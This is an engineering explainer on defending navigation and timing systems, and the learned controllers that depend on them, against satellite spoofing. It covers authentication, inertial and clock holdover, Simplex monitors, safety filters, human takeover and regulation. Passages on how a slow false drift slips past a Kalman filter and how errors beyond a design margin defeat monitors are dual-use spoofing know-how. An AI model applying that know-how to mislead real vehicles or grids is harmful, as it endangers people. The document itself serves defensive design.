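OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry an OSNMA-equipped tachograph, which records driving times, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Romania requires authenticated positions on new patrol vessels, and manufacturers sell OSNMA receivers for farming, surveying and timing. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA enhances secure GNSS timing for critical infrastructure* describes equipment from Oscilloquartz that combines OSNMA with a separate detector for rebroadcast signals. The vendor claims that this combination catches subtle timing errors.

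The tachograph rule makes it harder for drivers to falsify their records and doesn't cover steering. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses in which a failure can't injure anyone, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. The safety case for a driverless vehicle therefore can't rely on OSNMA alone.

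Galileo is also preparing a Signal Authentication Service, which will let receivers check the signal they use to measure distance. Satellites encrypt that signal's code, and receivers download encrypted fragments of the code in advance. A receiver records the signal, waits for OSNMA to release the key, decrypts the fragments and looks for them in its recording. If they appear at the expected moment, the distance measurement is probably genuine.

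In June 2025, Terris-Gallego, López-Salcedo and colleagues tried this in Barcelona with an encrypted signal from one satellite that Galileo doesn't use for normal positioning. *Testing Galileo SAS with Encrypted Signal-in-Space* reports that their equipment found fragments of every length tried, from 1 to 16 milliseconds, although the shorter ones stood out less clearly from the noise. They did not test the method against spoofing. The receiver needs storage and a connection for the downloads. With a 30-second wait for the key, a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels 500 metres before its receiver can check whether a measurement was genuine.

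In December 2025, Galileo's operators began internal tests on two satellites not used for normal positioning. They planned to encrypt the signal on all but three of Galileo's satellites during 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Even with encryption, an attacker could quickly rebroadcast the whole signal with its correct code, so receivers would still need to check the signal's delay or direction.

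### How long inertial navigation lasts

When a receiver withholds its position, the machine needs another way to know where it is. Inertial navigation starts from a known position and speed, then adds up measured accelerations and rotations. It needs no outside signal, so radio interference of the kind that jams satellites can't deny it a position. However, its errors also add up. If an accelerometer has a constant, uncorrected error *a*, the position error after a time *t* is

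½at²

A constant error of one thousandth of gravity in measured acceleration is 0.00981 metres per second squared. After 60 seconds, the position is wrong by ½ × 0.00981 × 60², or about 18 metres. The position error grows with the square of the time, so after ten minutes it is about 1.8 kilometres.

The same thing happens with a working sensor if the machine's estimate of its own tilt is off by 0.057 degrees, because a thousandth of gravity is then counted as sideways acceleration. If the gyroscope drifts, the tilt error grows, and the position error then grows faster still.

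Making an accelerometer a hundred times as accurate keeps a vehicle close to its calculated position for only ten times as long. With an error of one thousandth of gravity, the vehicle stays within 10 metres of that position for about 45 seconds. With a hundredth of that error, it does so for about seven and a half minutes. Road vehicles can stay accurate for longer by counting wheel turns, or by resetting their calculated speed to zero whenever they stop. Drones and ships have no equally simple reference.

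### How a false drift enters the inertial correction

While satellite signals are available, the Kalman filter that combines satellite and inertial data also estimates the inertial sensors' errors. If the satellite position keeps moving ahead of the inertial one, the filter treats the accelerometer as reading too low and adds a correction. These corrections make cheap sensors accurate enough to be useful, but an attacker who spoofs the satellite signals can cause the filter to add false ones.

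Suppose a vehicle's accelerometer is perfect, and a spoofer makes the satellite position drift with a false acceleration of one thousandth of gravity. The drift is small enough to pass the filter's test at each step. After a minute, the reported position is off by 18 metres and the reported speed by about 0.6 metres per second. If the filter has fully accepted the drift, it has also wrongly adjusted the accelerometer readings by a thousandth of gravity. The vehicle then detects the spoofing and switches to inertial navigation alone. Over the next minute, the speed error adds 35 metres and the wrong adjustment another 18, bringing the total position error to 71 metres.

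Designers have several ways to limit this:

- The filter can refuse corrections larger than the sensor's known error. If that error never exceeds one ten-thousandth of gravity, the filter should reject the correction in the example. An attacker who stays within the limit can still cause an error of about 180 metres in ten minutes.
- The software can run a second inertial calculation without recent satellite corrections. The two calculations separate as a false drift builds up, although the uncorrected one also drifts by itself.
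- Detectors can add up small discrepancies over several periods, as the cumulative-sum detectors at the water testbed did.
- After an alarm, the software can return to corrections that it saved before the attack and recalculate the position from there. This works only if the saved corrections are older than the attack.

### Terrain, images and other radio signals

Inertial navigation stays accurate for longer if another method occasionally corrects its position estimate. Terrain matching compares the heights of the ground along a machine's path with a stored map. A rise of 40 metres over a kilometre followed by a drop of 60 may fit only one place nearby, but over the sea or a flat plain many places fit equally well. Image matching compares a camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, and darkness, fog or fresh snow can spoil it. Neither method needs a radio link, and their errors don't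 grow with time as inertial errors do. The attacks on cameras described earlier may also affect image matching if it uses a learned network.

Transmitters on the ground can cover places without landmarks. Loran, a long-range radio system from the Second World War, uses powerful low-frequency signals that are much harder to jam than satellite signals, but its positions are usually less precise. Kassas, in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, names the United Kingdom, France, Saudi Arabia, Russia, South Korea and China among the countries deploying or modernising it.

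Kassas leads a laboratory that develops navigation using signals meant for other purposes. His team tracked a car by signals from mobile phone towers during live GPS jamming at Edwards Air Force Base in California. He reports errors of less than a metre on drones and at most a few metres on aircraft, without help from the phone companies. The laboratory has also used signals from Starlink communication satellites to calculate positions to within metres, and has used such satellites to navigate a ship off Greenland. These results come from the developers themselves, who used specialised receivers.

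Kassas argues that communication satellites are harder to disrupt because they are numerous, have stronger signals and use a wide range of frequencies. Many phone towers take their time from GNSS, so a false GNSS time could affect both GNSS and the towers meant to back it up. Towers also need power, and the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile networks.

### Clocks for grids and phone networks

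A substation doesn't move, so it needs only the correct time. A local clock can supply that until it drifts too far. If the clock runs fast or slow by a constant fraction *y*, its error after a time *t* is *yt*, which grows much more slowly than an inertial position error.

The table compares three clocks with two limits on timing error. Synchronised grid meters failed their accuracy standard when their timing was off by 26.5 microseconds, and many modern phone networks need timing accurate to within about 1.5 microseconds.

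| Constant error in the clock's rate | Time to drift 1.5 microseconds | Time to drift 26.5 microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a billion, as in a good quartz clock | 25 minutes | About 7 hours |
| One part in 100 billion, as in a small atomic clock | About 42 hours | About 31 days |
| One part in a trillion, as in a better atomic clock | About 17 days | About 10 months |

Real clocks also change their rate with temperature and age, so these times are only a guide.

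An atomic clock can detect false time as well as replace it. In the 11 minutes that false signals took to push the grid meter past its limit, an atomic clock with an error of one part in 100 billion would drift by less than 0.01 microseconds, so the gap between its time and the false satellite time would be obvious. However, operators often use satellites to correct the clock's rate, and a slow enough attack can corrupt that correction, as it can in inertial navigation. The same remedies apply, and the most important is to limit how far the satellite signal may adjust a clock whose normal drift is known.

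Fibre can also carry a time signal from a distant clock. Jammertest's organisers keep their spoofing equipment accurate with a rubidium atomic clock and a satellite signal that they relay by fibre from an undisturbed site. A grid operator could use a similar link but would have to protect it against false time messages.

### The defences compared

| Defence | What it can detect | What it restores | For how long | Use in 2026 |
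|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver checks | Jumps, and disagreement between satellite systems | A position from unaffected signals, if any remain | While those signals last | Common, but quality varies |
| Direction-sensing antennas | Counterfeit or rebroadcast signals from one place | Genuine signals, if the antenna can block the interference | While enough satellites remain visible | Specialised aircraft and prototypes for vehicles |
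| Galileo data authentication | False orbit and clock data | Nothing by itself | Not applicable | Operational, and compulsory in new EU tachographs |
| Galileo signal authentication | False distance measurements, after a delay | Nothing by itself | Not applicable | In testing |
| Inertial navigation | Sudden false movement | Position | Seconds to minutes with cheap sensors | Standard in aircraft and common in drones |
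| Terrain and image matching | A position that doesn't fit the surroundings | Position | While the view or terrain is distinctive | Some aircraft and drones |
| Loran | A large disagreement with satellites | Position and time | While the transmitters work | Some countries |
| Phone and communication-satellite signals | Disagreement with satellites | Position | While the networks work | Research trials |
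| Local atomic clocks | False time that moves faster than the clock drifts | Time | Hours to months, depending on the limit | Some telecom and grid sites |

Fixed sites are easier to protect than moving machines. A substation with an atomic clock can keep time without its satellite receiver for days while staff look for the cause of the problem. A drone that falls back on cheap inertial sensors can be off by more than the width of a road within perhaps a minute, so it needs a second source of position already running when the attack begins.

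## What a machine should do when it cannot trust its sensors

Detectors and backup sensors can reveal that a reading is false, but the machine must still act. Engineers usually design it either to switch to a fallback, which can be a simpler controller or a prepared safe action, or to limit the commands its main controller can give. They can prove that either method keeps the machine within its limits whatever the main controller does, so both suit learned controllers that nobody can fully check. The proofs assume that sensor errors stay below a known size, but an attacker can cause larger ones.

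### A monitor, a switching rule and a simpler controller

The best-known fallback design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

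Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle at 10 metres per second towards a stop line, and the fallback is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. If *v* is the speed and *a* the braking rate, the vehicle needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres

to stop. The monitor measures the distance to the line many times a second. While the distance is more than 25 metres, the learned controller drives. At 25 metres, the monitor disconnects it and applies the brakes, and the vehicle stops at the line.

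If the measured position may be wrong by up to 8 metres, the monitor has to switch at a measured distance of 33 metres. The true distance is then between 25 and 41 metres, so the vehicle stops somewhere between the line and 16 metres short of it.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. A vehicle at full speed 10 metres from a line it must not cross has not crossed it yet, but the brakes can no longer stop it in time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes confusing "has not crossed the line" with "can still stop before the line" as a common error in practice.

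The 8-metre margin covers only errors in position. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle needs another 5 metres. On a wet road that limits braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 33 metres and uses up the whole margin. If the measured speed is 9 metres per second when the true speed is 10, the monitor will calculate a stopping distance of about 20 metres instead of 25.

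The fallback can do less than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. In the example, the fallback only brakes, so engineers can check it thoroughly without checking the learned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies the same idea to path-following controllers that learn by trial and error. Engineers still have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

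### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A safety filter checks every command before it reaches the motors. If the command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. If it isn't, the filter replaces it with the closest safe command. One common rule is

h_next ≥ (1 − γ) × h_now

where *h* is the distance left to the limit and γ is a fraction that the designer chooses. The machine can then use up only a fraction γ of the remaining distance at each step, so it slows down as it approaches the limit.

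For example, if the filter checks the vehicle ten times a second and γ is 0.02, the highest permitted speed in metres per second is a fifth of the distance in metres. The limit is 10 metres per second at 50 metres from the line and 6 at 30 metres. If the learned controller requests 4 metres per second at 30 metres, the filter leaves the request unchanged, but it reduces a request for 10 to 6. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second never has to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared, but it starts to slow at 50 metres, whereas constant braking at that rate could start at 25. To allow for a position error of 8 metres, the filter subtracts 8 from the measured distance, so the vehicle starts to slow at a measured 58 metres.

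In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested such a margin on a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing machine. A person drove the Segway at 1 metre per second towards a limit 2 metres away, while the machine estimated its position with a camera. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. When the filter allowed for an error of up to 0.4 metres, both the estimated and real positions stayed within the limit.

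A balancing machine can't simply stop its wheels, so the filter must also check that a safe sequence of movements exists. The researchers' filter repeatedly predicted what a simple backup controller would do over the next second, and allowed only commands after which the backup could still keep the Segway upright and within the limit. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for machines with limited motor power and a bounded estimation error.

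A larger margin also has drawbacks. The vehicle stops farther from the line. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), very large robustness settings can also make a filter's commands change drastically in response to tiny changes in the estimated state. A vehicle might then brake and accelerate repeatedly near its limit.

### When the error is larger than the margin

Cosner and colleagues based their figure of 0.4 metres on measurements of the camera's ordinary errors, but a spoofer can cause larger ones. If the vehicle's monitor switches at a measured distance of 33 metres and a false signal makes the line seem farther away than it is, the vehicle will be closer than 33 metres when the monitor switches.

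| Extra distance added by the false signal | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 33 metres | Stops 8 metres short |
| 8 metres | 25 metres | Stops at the line |
| 12 metres | 21 metres | Crosses at 4 metres per second |
| 20 metres | 13 metres | Crosses at about 7 metres per second |
| 33 metres or more | None | Crosses at 10 metres per second |

The monitor and brakes work correctly in every row. The guarantee fails because the error exceeds the 8 metres the designer assumed. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* proves a more gradual version of this result for its own filters. For small errors, the machine stays within its original limits, and for larger ones the proof guarantees only that it stays within wider limits. The wider limits help if the designer has left empty space beyond the line, but not if the line marks a pedestrian crossing.

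Margins are suitable for ordinary sensor errors, but protection against spoofing needs a second source of information. Satellite spoofing can shift a position by kilometres, and even a margin of 100 metres would make the vehicle brake 125 metres before every line, which would be unworkable in a city.

### When the monitor reads the same false sensor

Suppose the line is 20 metres ahead but a false position makes it appear 60 metres ahead. If the learned controller and the monitor use the same receiver, the controller keeps driving and the monitor does not trigger a switch, so nothing applies the brakes even though they work. The protective software at Natanz failed in a similar way.

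*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of how such systems tolerate faults, states that Simplex does not address sensor spoofing. It also describes designs that restart a controller as often as every tenth of a second to remove malware from its memory. A restart can't correct a spoofed signal, because the next reading will also be false.

Al-Eryani studied a monitor that leaves the main controller in charge until the machine gets close to its limits. The proof shows that, without measurement noise, this monitor can guarantee safety against *q* false channels when an estimator could correct *q* corrupted sensors, and in general only then. Otherwise, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical readings.

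Al-Eryani illustrated this with a simulated mobile phone network of six cells, in which a learned controller shifts traffic between neighbouring cells. Many measurements come from customers' phones, so an attacker with enough phones could falsify some of them. The network had eight measurement channels and could tolerate one false channel, but the attacker controlled two. The table gives the largest departure from the target load. A value above 1 means a cell is overloaded.

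| How the monitor responded to the readings | Largest departure | When the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the one explanation that the attacker wanted it to | 52.9 | Never |
| Averaged the readings with ordinary least squares | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switched as soon as the readings had two explanations | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switched when any possible explanation came too close to the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |
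| The same, but ignored changes during its own observation period | 18.5 | Step 18, after the overload |

The fourth monitor kept the network safe and left the learned controller running for eight steps longer than the third. Least squares also worked in this run, but it isn't guaranteed to work against other attacks. The last row shows that even a cautious rule fails if it relies on a description of the network from a few moments earlier.

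A monitor may need less information than a full estimator. To stop the vehicle at the line, its monitor needs the distance ahead but not the position within the lane. The simulated network could tolerate two false channels instead of one when the safety limit applied to a single cell, and three when it applied to the total load. Trusted sensors helped more. With three counters that phones could not falsify, located inside the base stations, the network could tolerate false data on all six other channels.

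This work is a single-author preprint based on a simplified model, and its numbers apply only to that network. Designers can rely more on its general lesson, that a monitor needs at least some measurements the attacker can't reach.

### A drone that checks its sensors against each other

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that does not assume that any particular sensor is correct. Like the method for vehicles described earlier, the filter chooses a command that is safe for every position the readings allow. The researchers flew a drone around a square route inside a boundary 3 metres from the centre on each side, then falsified one of two position readings in four ways.

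With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the permitted area when the false reading was stuck at one value, scaled down to a quarter of the true value, or shifted by 1.5 metres. Random noise did not push it out. With the new filter on, the drone stayed within the permitted area in all four tests.

The drone had two position readings 1.5 metres apart and no way to tell which was correct, so the filter had to allow for both. Because of the shifted reading, the drone could go only about halfway to the right-hand boundary and couldn't reach the corners of its route on that side. When no command was safe for every possible position, the software made the drone stop moving.

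Hovering still requires accurate motion sensors. In this trial, the researchers altered the readings in software after the flight controller had produced them, so the controller still had accurate data for keeping the drone steady. An attack on the satellite receiver or gyroscope could have disrupted both the filter and the hovering. The second position reading was also an exact copy of the first, not a reading from a separate sensor, so the trial did not test how the filter handles ordinary disagreements between two real sensors.

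### Needless stops

A cautious monitor sometimes stops a machine that is in no danger. The two hardware trials give little guidance on how often this would happen, because neither Tan and colleagues nor Cosner and colleagues counted needless interventions. Both trials also used conventional controllers, so they don't show how often a learned controller would trigger the filter.

Even a very low rate of false alarms can cause many needless stops in a large fleet. If a monitor checks a car ten times a second and raises one false alarm per million checks, each car stops needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's, would have 108 needless stops an hour if every car were on the road. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce this number, but at 10 metres per second the car travels another metre before braking for each extra check.

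*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one way to reduce needless fallbacks. In an earlier design, the safe controller shared limited information with the complex one, so that the complex controller could avoid commands that would trigger a fallback. The newer design extends this cooperation to the software that interprets sensor data. The more the two sides share, the more carefully engineers have to check that one false reading can't mislead both.

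An attacker can also cause stops deliberately. Al-Eryani proved that an attacker who can push the system close to its limit can trigger the fallback at will, and that no monitor that reads only the affected channels can prevent this. The attacker may not need false data. Real traffic from a crowd of phones in one cell, or a person who steps in front of a driverless car, can trigger a correct response. A good monitor can therefore turn a dangerous attack into a disruptive one, but disrupting a hospital's power supply or a city's ambulances can also be dangerous.

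### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

CISA points out that each infrastructure sector has its own safe states. The table gives typical examples.

| System | Possible fallback | What the fallback still needs to measure | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Brake to a stop | Very little | Other trains have to know where it is |
| Driverless car | Brake in its lane, or pull over | Very little to brake, but lane and traffic to pull over | It may block traffic or emergency vehicles |
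| Aircraft | A simpler flight mode, then landing | Attitude, speed and height | Fuel, weather and the crew's workload |
| Power grid | Local generator controls, then disconnecting some customers | Frequency at each site | Spare generating capacity |

A train has the simplest fallback, because designers can make its brakes apply automatically when power or a control signal fails. But a stationary train is safe only if the signalling system can detect it. Near Fort Totten, the system failed to detect a stopped train and sent another towards it.

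An aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback needs some trustworthy measurements until it lands. If the airspeed reading is unreliable, pilots can set a known combination of nose angle and engine power, but they need to know the nose angle to do this. Switching off one automatic function can also be safe if the aircraft flies well without it, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. It also helps to check in advance that a safe route still exists. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes such a check for cars. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the software tests whether the car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A delivery drone with a limited battery could use a similar test.

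A power grid has to keep generation and consumption in balance at every moment. Suppose a 50-hertz grid loses a tenth of its generation, and the energy stored in its spinning machines equals five seconds of full output. The frequency then starts to fall at

50 × 0.1 / (2 × 5) = 0.5 hertz per second

If nothing responds, the grid's frequency falls to 49 hertz in about two seconds. A learned controller that switched off would let it keep falling. Grids therefore rely on automatic controls at individual generators, which measure the frequency themselves and adjust their output. Because the frequency is almost the same throughout a connected grid, each control can use its own measurement, and one false measurement need not mislead all of them. These local controls can stabilise a grid without data on the flow through every line, but they can't detect whether a particular line is overloaded. Operators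 still need an accurate estimate of the whole grid's state soon afterwards.

### Human takeover

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four ways of sharing control between people and AI in infrastructure:

- With the human out of the loop, the machine acts alone within fixed safety limits. They suggest this for routine operation and for tasks that are too fast for people.
- With the human on the loop, the machine acts alone while a person watches and can take over. They suggest this for steady operation and predictive maintenance.
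- With the human in the loop, the machine needs a person's approval before it acts. They suggest this for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after a failure.
- With the human in command, people set the machine's goals, limits and rules in advance. They suggest this for crises that involve political, legal or ethical choices.

A system can combine these modes or switch between them. The recommendations come from a review of research and standards, and Sharma and Pursiainen did not test them in trials.

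The main argument for human takeover is that people can use information the machine doesn't have. For example, an operator who doubts a tank's level reading can send someone to look at the tank. Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that people are better at reinterpreting an unfamiliar situation and improvising. CISA recommends training staff to check AI against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses.

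However, people are often too slow. If a remote driver needs five seconds to understand a situation, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 50 metres, twice its stopping distance. The same false data on a screen can also mislead people, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information impair people's judgement when they are most needed. Operators used to automation may be out of practice at manual control. One person may also have to supervise many machines, and requests for help can pile up quickly, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

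Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human approval or command for transport emergencies, but this can't apply to the first few seconds. A car about to hit someone has to brake before anyone can approve it. It is more practical for the machine to enter its safe state automatically and for a person to decide when it can resume. The person has time to look for independent evidence, provided the safe state lasts long enough. This works well for a water pump and reasonably well for a train, but an aircraft or a grid has to remain under active control while the person decides.

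### What laws, standards and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those used as safety components in managing road traffic, digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved through backup and fail-safe plans. It also calls for measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the Act allows fully automated operation but requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and, where appropriate, to have built-in limits they can't override.

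These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The legal duty to be "as resilient as possible" doesn't specify how large a false reading the vehicle in the example must withstand. An assessor could reasonably ask for evidence of resilience, but two assessors could accept very different evidence.

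The guidance by CISA and its partners is more practical but voluntary. It advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, record the AI's inputs and outputs, and learn the conditions under which the AI gives wrong results. Operators should test a system away from the live plant first, and later with real hardware. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

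The guidance leaves the thresholds to each operator. The goals in its worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, include 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. The example requires only that false alarms be "rare", and it sets no test for false sensor data. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment.

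Two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC come closer to the engineering problem. Sharma and Pursiainen describe ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, as covering AI in safety functions, including the use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, which is essentially the Simplex idea. As a technical report, TR 5469 informs engineers but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control of it and verify that this works, and how the system should react to uncertainty. An assessor could use it to test a handover. But as Sharma and Pursiainen describe them, neither document specifies how large or prolonged a false reading a machine must survive.

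So none of these texts sets a testable standard for handling false sensor data. For the vehicle, such a standard would need to state which sensors may give false readings, how large the error may be and how fast it may grow, and what outcome is acceptable. It might require the vehicle to stop before the line when any one position source drifts by up to 50 metres, with no more than one needless stop per 1,000 hours. Without the limit on needless stops, a vehicle that never moves would meet the standard.

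If a vehicle passed 300 independent trials without a failure, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in less than 1 per cent of trials under the same conditions. An attacker would look for different conditions, so the standard would also need trials in which skilled testers knew the design and chose the false readings themselves.
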